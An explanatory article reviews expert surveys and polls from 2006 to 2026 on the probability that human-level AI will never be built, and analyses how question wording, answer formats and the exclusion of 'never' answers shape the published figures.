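# Expert and forecaster estimates that human-level AI will never be built

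## What it means to say that human-level AI will never be built

Human-level AI is, roughly, a machine that can do the work people do about as well as they do it. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes an early poll by the AI researcher Donald Michie, who asked 67 British and American computer scientists in the early 1970s how many years they expected human-level AI to take. Dozens of surveys, forecasting tournaments and betting markets have since asked some version of Michie's question, but very few have asked directly for the probability that human-level AI will never be built.

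The existing figures make "never" a minority answer. In the spring of 2026, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that human-level AI exists, which leaves at most about 20% for never. When Müller and Bostrom asked 170 respondents in 2012 and 2013 for the year by which human-level AI would be as likely as not to have arrived, 4.1% ticked "never".

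The 4.1% is a share of people, and the 20% is the probability that human-level AI will not be built by 2100. Neither is the probability that it will never be built, and much of the confusion on this subject comes from reading such numbers that way.

### What would have to arrive

Most expert surveys ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but their definitions of it differ. Müller and Bostrom define it as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers that used a much stricter definition, under which HLMI is achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than ...". The definition in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) falls between these two, requiring machines to outperform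 the median paid worker on more than 90% of economically relevant tasks.

An estimate of the probability that human-level AI will never be built means little unless the definition is given. Suppose machines one day do nearly all work but never master a few tasks, such as some kinds of surgery. Human-level AI would then have arrived under Müller and Bostrom's definition, which requires machines to handle most professions, but it would never arrive under the definition of Grace and colleagues, which requires them to handle every task. Any machine that meets the stricter definition also meets the looser one, so a consistent person must give "never" at least as much probability under the stricter definition.

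Survey respondents give inconsistent dates for closely related milestones. Besides high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), Grace and colleagues asked about full automation of labor (FAOL), when machines could carry out every occupation. Occupations are made of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. But the combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and FAOL a 50% chance by 2116. The gap persists in the latest wave of the same survey series, which researchers answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for all occupations. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. If a change of wording can move the 50% date by almost seventy years, there is little reason to expect the probability of "never" to be unaffected by wording.

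Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans, but each forecaster tests for it differently. The Forecasting Research Institute requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks in it, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. A system could pass this test without being able to do physical work. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026 using a looser definition, which requires a system to handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report of the poll, 22.3% of them said that such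 a system already exists, which rules out "never" for those respondents. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's stricter test, its median expert expected AGI around 2050 if it arrives before 2100 at all.

Transformative AI means AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution, whether or not the machines match humans at every task. Someone could therefore think transformative AI almost certain and still doubt that machines will ever do every task better than people. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a similar idea, using a scale by the forecaster Nate Silver on which electricity is a level 8 technology, agriculture level 9 and the rise of humans level 10. On average the experts gave AI a 24% chance of reaching level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance of reaching level 10.

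### The probability of never as a limit

Let F(t) stand for the probability that human-level AI has arrived by year t. As t grows, F(t) can rise or stay flat, but it cannot fall, because an arrival does not un-happen. It also cannot pass 100%. So it must settle toward some ceiling, and the probability of never is the distance between that ceiling and certainty:

P(never) = 1 − lim F(t), as t → ∞

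Two such curves could be identical up to 2100, starting near zero, crossing 50% around 2060 and reaching 80% in 2100. After that, one keeps rising, to 90% by 2150 and 99% by 2300, and approaches 100%, while the other stays at 80% permanently. A forecaster who holds the rising curve thinks human-level AI may come very late but will come, and so gives "never" a probability of zero. A forecaster who holds the flat curve gives "never" a probability of 20%. The two forecasters would still give the same probabilities if asked about 2040, 2075 or 2100.

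The residual after 2100, meaning whatever probability is left once arrival by 2100 is subtracted, therefore has two parts:

1 − F(2100) = P(arrival after 2100) + P(never)

The probability that human-level AI will not be built by 2100 sets a maximum for the probability that it will never be built. It covers two outcomes, that human-level AI is built after 2100 and that it is never built. To estimate the probability of each, a forecaster needs an argument about the centuries after 2100.

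A forecast of human-level AI involves both whether it will arrive and when. If q is the probability that it never arrives, and G(t) is the probability that it arrives by year t given that it arrives eventually, then the overall probability of arrival by year t is F(t) = (1 − q) × G(t). A forecaster who puts q at 20% can name a year for a 10% or 50% chance of arrival, but not for a 90% chance, because F(t) never exceeds 80%. The 50% date, which newspapers often print, implies only that the forecaster puts q at no more than 50%. A date given on the assumption that human-level AI will arrive describes G(t) and provides no information about q.

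### Four different claims

People make at least four claims that sound like "human-level AI will never be built". One is that literal claim, and another is that it will not be built by 2100. The second follows from the first, but it leaves open the possibility that human-level AI will be built after 2100, as the two curves show.

A third, very common claim is that current methods will not produce human-level AI. At Davos in January 2026, Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will never achieve humanlike intelligence. But he added that a completely different approach is needed, according to Fortune (2026), which suggests he thinks the goal is achievable. Respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) were also judging a method, rather than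 whether AGI will ever be built. More than three-quarters of them agreed that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI, according to Fortune (2025); The Decoder puts the number of participants at 475.

The Cybernews poll is small and available only through secondhand reports, but it is useful because the same people answered both questions. Playtech reports that 52.4% said AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough and 3.9% said nobody can achieve it. Those shares correspond to 54 and 4 researchers. For superintelligence, a system well beyond the best human experts, the share who thought a breakthrough necessary rose to 69.6%, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*.

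Doubts about current methods are a reason to expect human-level AI later. They raise the probability that it will never be built only for someone who also thinks that no other method will be found, however long people look. In *AI Survival Stories*, a philosophical paper on how humanity might survive AI, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly suggest that such doubts may matter more for the next few decades than for the next few millennia.

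Finally, some claims give the share of experts who answer "never", which can be higher or lower than the average probability those experts put on it. If a hundred researchers each put 10% on never, a poll that asks whether human-level AI will ever come will find no one who says no. If ten are instead certain it is impossible and ninety are certain it will come, the average probability is still 10%, but the same poll will find that 10% say no. If all hundred put 30% on never and 17.5% on each of four spans of years, a poll that asks for the single most likely option will find that 100% choose "never".

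The share of respondents who say "never" also depends on who takes the survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. If so, the surveys will understate the share of experts who would say "never".

### Why it might never arrive

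There are four broad reasons why F(t) might level off below 100%:

- Scientific barriers: the problem is too hard, and researchers never solve it.
- A ban: humanity could build the machines but forbids the work, and the prohibition holds.
- Extinction or collapse: a war, a pandemic or some other disaster ends the research first.
- Loss of interest: money and talent drift elsewhere and nobody finishes the job.

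Cappelen and colleagues call two of these outcomes a technical plateau, in which scientific barriers prevent AI systems from becoming extremely powerful, and a cultural plateau, in which humanity bans the research that would make them so. By "extremely powerful" they mean capable of threatening humanity's survival, and they consider a period of a few thousand years. This threshold is different from human level, though they think millions of human-level systems in charge of large parts of the economy and of weapons could be dangerous enough to meet it. An estimate of the chance that HLMI will never arrive is therefore relevant to how likely a technical plateau is, but doesn't measure it directly.

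The causes overlap. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a world in which the science is impossible and humanity bans it anyway, never learning that the ban was unnecessary. They also concede that when progress stalls because of a lack of funding or norms inside the research community, the case could count as either plateau. Loss of interest is similarly hard to classify. To avoid counting the same future twice, they take the obstacles in order and ask how likely each is to prevent human-level AI if the earlier ones have failed. For illustration, if scientific barriers have a 10% chance, a lasting ban has a 10% chance given no barriers, and collapse has a 5% chance given neither, the total is 10% + 9% + about 4%, or roughly 23%, rather than the 25% that simple addition would give.

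Many surveys tell respondents to rule out some of these causes. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Grace and colleagues gave the same instruction for their HLMI question, but not for the one about full automation of labor. In a 2011 survey, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked respondents to assume that no global catastrophe halts progress. All of these wordings clearly exclude nuclear war. It is unclear whether a worldwide ban on AI research counts as a "major negative disruption", and respondents presumably interpreted the phrase differently.

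Grace and colleagues went further and told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Their survey therefore counts a machine that engineers could build but choose not to. This removes some of the effect of a ban or a loss of interest, at least late in the process, though if funding ended decades earlier, the machine would still not be feasible. Under all these instructions, the main remaining reason to answer "never" is a scientific barrier. The answers are therefore suited to studying a technical plateau, but people who give collapse a real chance should hold a higher all-causes probability of never than they would report in such a survey.

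### How forecasters put the question

The format of a question determines whether respondents can answer "never." A fixed-probability question asks for the year by which HLMI will have a given chance of existing, such as 50%. Someone who thinks the chance will never reach 50% can't answer accurately unless the form allows for that view.

A fixed-year question asks for the probability that human-level AI will exist by a given year. Even someone certain that it is impossible can answer, but the remaining probability combines "later" with "never". The two formats also produce different estimates. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined the raw answers collected by Grace and colleagues, who randomly assigned each researcher a format. Researchers asked when the chance of HLMI would reach 50% gave a median of 20 years. Those asked for the chance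 of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of 50%.

Some surveys include a "never" option in fixed-probability questions. A respondent who chooses it for 90% does not expect the probability that human-level AI will arrive ever to reach 90%, which is a much weaker claim than saying that its arrival is impossible.

On a prediction market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays, for example, one dollar if human-level AI arrives by a stated date, and observers read a price of 30 cents as a probability of about 30%. This method doesn't work for "never," because a contract on it would have no date on which to pay its holders.

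Multiple choice is the simplest format and presents "never" most plainly. At AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, participants used wireless voting devices to choose among several spans of years and "never", so the result was a count of how many people chose each option.

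## Polls that count how many experts answer "never"

At the AI@50 conference in 2006, 50 of 123 voters (41%) said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. In Müller and Bostrom's survey six years later, only 4.1% answered "never". Opinion among AI researchers probably didn't change that much in six years. The two polls asked different people different questions, and "never" meant something different in each.

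### The votes at AI@50

The organizers asked 39 multiple-choice questions over three days and did not publish the answers. Müller, who had attended, and Bostrom later obtained the counts and printed three questions from the first day. In each, respondents chose the earliest date at which something would happen.

| What would have to happen | Votes | Within 50 years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
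| Machines can simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence | 123 | 23 (19%) | 50 (41%) | 50 (41%) |
| People understand the brain's basic operations well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought | 89 | 44 (49%) | 26 (29%) | 19 (21%) |
| People understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought | 110 | 51 (46%) | 44 (40%) | 15 (14%) |

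"Every other aspect" of human intelligence is an extremely demanding definition. The phrase echoes the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth meeting, which conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. A voter in 2006 who expected machines to do every job, but never to grieve or find a joke funny, could honestly have chosen "never". The questions about the brain mention only "human thought" and don't include the word "every".

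Turnout differed between the questions, which complicates the comparison. Thirty-four fewer people voted on the brain's basic operations than on human intelligence as a whole, so the drop from 41% to 21% could in principle come entirely from "never" voters skipping that question. But turnout is a poor explanation for the drop to 14%, because only 13 fewer people voted on the brain's architecture. Suppose all 13 had answered "never" about human intelligence, and so had all 15 who answered "never" about the architecture. If everyone who voted on the architecture also voted on human intelligence, that still leaves 22 people whose answer depended on the wording. They thought machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, yet expected people to understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought.

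The figures of 21% and 14% are also weak evidence about human-level AI, because engineers might build it without understanding the brain. Someone could answer "never" to both brain questions and still expect machines to do all human work by 2060.

According to Müller and Bostrom, the conference hosted many prominent AI researchers, including every living participant of the 1956 meeting, along with a few theoreticians and some graduate students funded by DARPA, the American military research agency. *AI@50 Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that collects AI forecasts, cites the researcher Luke Muehlhauser's concerns that many of the voters were probably students rather than experts and that some may have read the question as partly about consciousness. The printed counts do not separate students from professors, so they cannot be used to check whether the students were more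 skeptical.

The worry about consciousness is more serious, because people can expect machines to become capable and still doubt that they will ever be conscious. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers in May 2024 and asked for the probability that no AI system will ever have subjective experience, meaning the capacity to feel and perceive the world from a point of view. The average answer was 29%. The survey also listed kinds of work that AI might do at human level, such as acting as a therapist or a judge, and there was none that most of the researchers thought required subjective experience. If even a modest number of the AI@50 voters counted consciousness as an "aspect of human intelligence", the 41% overstates how many of them thought human-level AI impossible.

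### Etzioni's poll of AAAI Fellows

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, polled a more senior group. In March 2016 the AAAI sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows. It gives that title for sustained contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years. The survey's only question was when "we will achieve" superintelligence, which it defined in Nick Bostrom's words as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reproduces the question.

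Eighty Fellows replied, a response rate of 41%. None chose the next 10 years, 6 (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years and 20 (25%) chose "never".

These respondents were Fellows, not students, but Etzioni asked them about superintelligence, which is a higher bar than human-level AI. A Fellow who expected machines to match people but advance no further would have had to answer "never", so the share of Fellows who thought human-level AI would never come was probably below 25%. Etzioni also didn't ask them to assume that science would continue undisturbed. A Fellow who expected a lasting ban or the collapse of civilization could have answered "never" without believing in any scientific barrier.

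Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* as evidence that few experts consider AI a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, that Etzioni had asked a poor survey question and then misinterpreted the answers. More than half of the respondents in Bostrom's surveys had given dates over 25 years away for even a 50% chance of human-level AI, so most people were bound to choose "more than 25 years" for superintelligence. That option covered 26 years and any later date, however distant. Etzioni then described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and treated those who chose the option as unworried, although Russell, who was worried, had chosen it himself.

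Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni's headline could just as well have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. That overstates the result in the other direction. A Fellow who thought superintelligence was 60% likely to arrive, sometime after 2041, would have chosen "more than 25 years" without thinking it inevitable. That option was also so broad that it may have lowered the "never" share, since a Fellow torn between "in a few centuries" and "never" could have chosen it.

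They also warned against declaring that a powerful technology will never arrive. Their example was Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist of his day, who in 1933 called the extraction of energy from atoms "moonshine". Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. But a single case picked because the expert was wrong cannot show how often experts who say "never" are wrong. In a published response, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous Fellow's insult to Bostrom and defended using data on expert opinion, but he did not address the complaint about his answer options.

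### What researchers answered in 2025 and 2026

Among recent polls, the one by Cybernews in October 2026 comes closest to offering "never" as an answer. In it, 4 of the 103 researchers said that nobody can achieve AGI. That 4% is hard to compare with the 41% from 2006, because Cybernews used a much looser definition than "every other aspect of human intelligence" and polled a different and fairly small group of people. Skepticism may still have shrunk, given how much AI systems improved in those twenty years.

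*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a far larger survey, with answers from 4,260 AI researchers found through recent preprints. The survey asked how far they agreed that "artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable", and 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% took neither side. The 24% is not a "never" share, because someone who disagrees that AGI is inevitable may still think it could be built.

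Anyone convinced that AGI will never come should disagree with that statement, but so should someone who thinks AGI is 80% likely, because 80% is well short of inevitable. The 24% therefore includes both people who rule AGI out and people who just don't call it certain, and the survey had no separate "never" option to distinguish them. O'Donovan and colleagues also deliberately left AGI undefined because its meaning is contested. Some of the disagreement seems to have been with hype about AGI rather than with its possibility, since 10% of those who did not think AGI inevitable named hype as their main worry about AI, compared with 2% of those who did.

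Read literally, the 51% figure means that about half of the respondents put the probability of never at zero, though people often use "inevitable" for things they only strongly expect. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the same survey, lists "a sense of technological inevitability" among its main findings, although 51% is only a bare majority.

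The survey was published in 2026, but the researchers answered it in June and July 2024. Only about 5% of those invited completed it, and O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people who choose to answer such surveys are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

In a survey for the AAAI's 2025 study of the future of AI research, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. This is the most quoted skeptical figure of recent years. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), a panel of 24 experienced researchers wrote the study, drawing on feedback from the wider AI community. Etzioni and Russell were both on the panel.

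Even "very unlikely" leaves some chance, and the doubt concerns only current methods. The respondents' answers to another question suggest that many had an alternative in mind. Asked how much of human-level reasoning would have to come from symbolic techniques, which manipulate explicit rules and logic instead of learning patterns from data, 62% of those who answered put the minimum at half or more. That question presupposes that human-level reasoning is reachable, so the answers can't be counted as votes against "never". But they show that a respondent who rejects "current approaches" could mean that AI needs a different mixture of methods. The panel's chapter on robots and other AI systems with bodies reported "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to human-level performance.

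The 76% may also be based on fewer people than reports of it imply. The AAAI (2025) survey had 475 respondents in total, about 20% of them students. But respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and only 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% those on embodied AI. The number who judged the scaling of current approaches could therefore be well below 475. They were judging the methods of 2024 and early 2025.

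### Why a quarter of experts is not a 25% chance

Etzioni's 25% means that 20 of 80 people answered "never". It doesn't show how sure they were, or how much doubt the other 60 had.

Two invented versions of the same poll show how much this matters:

- The 20 who chose "never" each gave it a 55% probability, and the other 60 gave it 2%. The average probability of never is about 15%.
- The 20 who chose "never" each gave it 99%, and the other 60 gave it 20%. The average is about 40%.

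Both groups would have produced exactly Etzioni's result.

It is possible to work out how wide the range is. Suppose that people choose "never" only when they think it more likely than not, and let s be the share who do. The average probability is lowest when those people are barely over 50% and everyone else is at zero, and highest when they are certain and everyone else is just under 50%:

s/2 < average probability of never < (1 + s)/2

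For Etzioni's Fellows, with s at 25%, the average could be anywhere from 12.5% to 62.5%. For the AI@50 question about every aspect of human intelligence, it could be anywhere from about 20% to 70%. The range is wider if respondents chose the option they thought most likely. With four options, "never" can be the most likely at just over 25%, which lowers the bottom of Etzioni's range to about 6%.

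These are extreme cases, and real opinions presumably fall somewhere between them. Dreksler and colleagues' survey on machine consciousness gives some idea of where, because it asked each researcher for a probability. The median researcher put the chance that AI will never have subjective experience at 10%, but the average was 29% because a minority gave much larger numbers. At least half gave "never" a probability of 10% or more, including many who would have named a date if forced to choose, and whose doubt a headcount would therefore have recorded as zero.

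A survey that doesn't ask for the probability directly can still make "never" less ambiguous by tying the answer to a stated level of confidence, as Müller and Bostrom did.

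## Surveys that attach "never" to a probability

Müller and Bostrom asked each respondent for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of existing. Each question had a box marked "never". Even someone who thought HLMI was 85% likely to arrive eventually would have to tick "never" for the 90% question.

Ticking "never" is a stronger claim at lower percentages. If q is again the probability that HLMI never arrives, ticking "never" at 90% implies that q is above 10%, ticking it at 50% implies that q is above 50%, and ticking it at 10% implies that q is above 90%. To be consistent, anyone who ticks "never" at 10% must also tick it at 50% and 90%. The three answers together place each respondent in one of four ranges of q, which a poll with a single "never" option can't do.

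### The 2011 conference poll

An earlier, smaller poll used nearly the same question. For *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) collected 35 forms, a response rate of about 41%, at a machine intelligence conference run by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They defined human-level machine intelligence as a system that can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills.

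Two of the 35 respondents gave answers that implied HLMI was impossible. Another three implied a probability between 50% and 90% that it would ever be built. The remaining 30 gave a year for each probability, with medians of 2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2150 for 90%.

Respondents were invited to answer "never" if they believed "such a milestone will never be reached". That wording suits someone who thinks HLMI impossible, but it is poor guidance for someone who thinks it 80% likely. That person expects HLMI to arrive, yet "never" is their only correct answer when asked for the year by which it is 90% likely. Three people evidently realised this. Others may have written a very distant year instead, so three is probably a minimum. The latest date anyone gave for a 50% chance was 3050, and one respondent gave the year 10,000 for a 90% chance. That answer implies a more than 10% chance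 that HLMI does not arrive within the few thousand years that Cappelen and colleagues consider, although it doesn't count as a "never".

Sandberg and Bostrom call the poll informal. They warn that the respondents selected themselves and that some came in groups whose members presumably thought alike. Only eight respondents worked mainly in AI and robotics. Another eight came from computer science and engineering, six from philosophy, and the rest from fields ranging from literature to physics.

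The poll included one forecast that could be checked within a month. The median respondent gave IBM's Watson computer a 64.5% chance of beating the human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and it won. There is no similar check on estimates of "never". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that experts have no track record of predicting AGI, so it is hard to tell whether to trust their probabilities.

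### The 2012–13 survey

Müller and Bostrom sent their questionnaire to four groups with quite different attitudes to AI:

| Group | Invited | Responded | Median year for 50% | Median year for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on AGI | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2040 | 2065 |
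| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 (10%) | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited living authors in AI | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2040 | 2075 |

Assuming that science would continue without major disruption, respondents could choose a year from 2012 to 5000 for each probability or tick "never". Two people (1.2%) ticked "never" for the 10% probability, seven (4.1%) for 50% and 28 (16.5%) for 90%. The 90% result is close to that of the 2011 poll, in which five of 35 respondents (14%) either thought HLMI was impossible or put its eventual chance below 90%.

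The cutoff at 5000 probably had little effect, though it would have left the person who wrote "10,000" in 2011 with no accurate option except "never".

Müller and Bostrom did not publish the "never" counts by group, although the AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 responses. They describe those participants as committed to the view that AI research should return to the goal of general intelligence. If none of the 28 people who ticked "never" at 90% came from the AGI conferences, then 29% of the other respondents ticked it. Without counts by group, readers also can't tell whether the most-cited authors, whose opinion most readers would want, were more or less doubtful than the philosophers.

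Refusals to take part are another problem. Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher best known for arguing that AI research had misunderstood human thought, had given a keynote at the philosophy conference. He told Müller and Bostrom that he wouldn't think of answering "such a biased questionnaire" and that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. If many people declined for the same reason, the survey missed the people most likely to tick "never".

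To test whether non-respondents expected HLMI later, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to reply. Three did. The two from the most-cited group gave earlier dates than that group's average, while the one from the philosophy conference gave a date for a 90% chance of HLMI that was 169 years later than that group's median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but said the sample was too small for a confident judgment. Because 25 of the 28 still did not reply, the test provides almost no evidence about people like Dreyfus.

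If one in ten of the 379 people who did not respond would have ticked "never" at 50%, the share among everyone invited would have been about 8%, twice the published figure.

### The 17.8% who said that no method will work

The same questionnaire contains a result that looks much more skeptical. Before asking for dates, Müller and Bostrom listed research approaches and asked which might contribute most to HLMI. Respondents could tick as many as they liked, and the final option was "No method will ever contribute to this aim". About 30 people, or 17.8% of those who responded, ticked it.

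Taken literally, that option means that HLMI is impossible, or at least that nobody will ever build it by any method. If all 30 had meant that, they should have ticked "never" at every level of probability, but only two people ticked it at 10% and seven at 50%. At least 23 of the 30 therefore did not tick it at 50%, and unless they skipped the question, they named a year by which they thought HLMI was as likely as not to exist.

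The 30 respondents who said that no method can contribute to HLMI are close in number to the 28 who ticked "never" at 90%, but the published tables do not show whether they were mostly the same people. Müller and Bostrom report no relevant correlations between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave. This is slight evidence against a large overlap, though a comparison of dates would miss people who ticked "never" instead of naming one. Even a complete overlap would not make the answers consistent, because thinking that HLMI has less than a 90% chance is very different from thinking that no method can contribute to it.

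Some respondents may have read the option as meaning that no single method would be enough, or that none of the listed approaches deserved credit. A clerical error is also possible. The same table gives 2.6% for Bayesian nets, a standard technique for reasoning with probabilities, but no whole number of people out of 170 produces that percentage, since four would be 2.4% and five would be 2.9%. Whatever the explanation, the 17.8% is poor evidence for how many respondents thought HLMI impossible. The date question had better-defined terms and was directly about arrival.

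### Bounds on the average probability of never

Neither survey asked anyone for q, but the "never" answers put limits on its average. These limits do not appear in the reports but follow from the published counts if every respondent answered consistently and everyone who did not tick "never" named a year.

| Where the respondent answered "never" | Implied probability of never | 2011 poll | 2012–13 survey |
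|---|---|---|---|
| At 10%, 50% and 90% | 90–100% | 2 | 2 |
| At 50% and 90% | 50–90% | 0 | 5 |
| At 90% only | 10–50% | 3 | 21 |
| Nowhere | 0–10% | 30 | 142 |
| All respondents | | 35 | 170 |

For the 2012–13 survey, the lowest possible average puts everyone at the bottom of their range:

(2 × 90% + 5 × 50% + 21 × 10% + 142 × 0%) / 170 ≈ 3.8%

The highest puts everyone at the top:

(2 × 100% + 5 × 90% + 21 × 50% + 142 × 10%) / 170 ≈ 18.4%

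The same calculation for the 2011 poll, counting the two people who implied impossibility at 100%, gives about 6.6% to 18.6%. If they meant only that the chance would never reach 10%, the lower figure falls to 6%.

The familiar 4.1% is therefore near the bottom of the range for the average probability of never, and the true average could be more than four times as large. The median is less uncertain, because 142 of 170 respondents (84%) in the 2012–13 survey named a year by which they gave HLMI a 90% chance of existing. The median respondent thus put the probability of never at 10% or less.

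Most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the 142 people who did not tick "never" for any question. They could add from 0 percentage points to the average, if they were all sure that HLMI would come, to 8.4 points, if they all gave "never" a 9% or 10% chance. The 21 who ticked "never" only at 90% could add between 1.2 and 6.2 points. If everyone were at the middle of their range, the average would be about 11%, but there is no evidence in the data that they were. A fourth question, asking for the year by which HLMI would have a 99% chance, would have separated those who were nearly certain it would come from those with real doubts.

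Asking about three levels of probability still gives a much narrower range for the average probability of "never" than asking about one. If the survey had asked only about the 50% level, where 4.1% ticked "never", the average could have been anywhere between about 2% and 52%. Adding the answers at 10% and 90% lowered the upper limit to 18.4%.

These limits apply only to the people who responded, and only to a future in which science goes on undisturbed.

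### What happens when "never" is left out of the average

Müller and Bostrom printed the "never" counts in a separate table and noted that these answers "did not enter in to the averages above". The exclusion is understandable, because "never" can't be averaged with years, but it means that the dates describe only respondents who expected the chance of HLMI to reach the level in question.

A median can include "never" because it depends only on the order of the answers, so an analyst can rank every "never" after the latest year. At 90%, 28 of the 170 answers were "never". Leaving them out puts the median between the 71st and 72nd of the remaining 142 answers. Including them moves it 14 places later, to between the 85th and 86th. At 50%, including the "never" answers moves the median only three or four places, and at 10% only one.

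Müller and Bostrom's tables do not show how the answers were spaced, so those 14 places cannot be converted into years. If many people chose the round year 2075, the median might hardly change. Sandberg and Bostrom published quartiles for the 2011 poll, which give some idea of how large the shift could be. Of the 30 people who gave a year for every probability, half put the 90% date at 2150 or earlier, and three-quarters put it at 2250 or earlier. Counting the five "never" answers as infinitely late would move the median to somewhere between those two dates. The median 50% date would move from 2050 to somewhere between 2050 and 2080.

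Means are much more sensitive. If "never" counts as infinitely late, a single such answer makes the mean date infinite. Even treating it as the year 5000, the latest on the form, changes the results a great deal:

| Chance of HLMI | "Never" answers | Published median | Published mean | Mean with "never" as the year 5000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 2022 | 2036 | 2071 |
| 50% | 7 | 2040 | 2081 | 2201 |
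| 90% | 28 | 2075 | 2183 | 2647 |

The choice of 5000 is arbitrary, which is a good reason to prefer medians.

Excluding the "never" answers matters most for the survey's boldest conclusion, that experts think AI will "very likely" reach human ability by 2075. That year is the median date for a 90% chance among the 142 of 170 respondents who thought the chance would ever get that high. The other respondents, about one in six, answered "never". So about 71 people, or 42% of all respondents, gave 2075 or an earlier year.

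Later accounts of the survey often omit the "never" answers. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, for example, lists the medians for each group but doesn't mention that some respondents said "never".

Müller and Bostrom excluded "never" in a different way when they asked about the consequences of HLMI, by telling respondents to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist". On that assumption, respondents gave an average probability of 31% to a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity. The overall probability is the average of each person's answer multiplied by the probability they gave to HLMI ever arriving. The average probability of "never" was between 3.8% and 18.4%, so the overall probability would be roughly 25% to 30% if people's doubts about arrival were unrelated to their fears about the outcome.

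### Walsh's survey of AI and robotics experts

Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) repeated Müller and Bostrom's date question with the same definition of HLMI. Walsh suspected that their results relied too heavily on AGI enthusiasts. In January and February 2017, he surveyed 200 authors from two leading AI conferences and 101 robotics experts. For comparison, he collected 548 responses from readers of an article on the news site The Conversation.

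His experts were much more cautious than Müller and Bostrom's respondents, and the readers were not:

| Group | Median year for 10% | Median year for 50% | Median year for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Readers of The Conversation | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

Walsh's respondents chose from a list of dates that ran from 2025 to 2100 in uneven steps, followed by "after 2100" and "never". He calculated the medians by adding up the answers date by date and interpolating between the two dates nearest the halfway point. This method can include people who answered "never" by keeping them in the total without counting them toward any date. But Walsh does not say whether he kept them in, and he does not report in the text how many there were.

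The experts' medians for a 90% chance, 2109 and 2118, should be read with caution for another reason. The last year on the list was 2100, so Walsh must have assigned a date to "after 2100" to interpolate them. Both medians depend on that date, which the paper does not give.

The two medians show that more than half of the experts in each group answered "after 2100" or "never" when asked about a 90% chance. That holds whether or not Walsh kept the "never" answers in his calculation. The result would be much more striking if most of them had chosen "never" than if nearly all had chosen "after 2100". Walsh offered both options, so he had the numbers to separate late arrival from no arrival. Publishing them would have given a second set of bounds from a larger and less self-selected group of experts.

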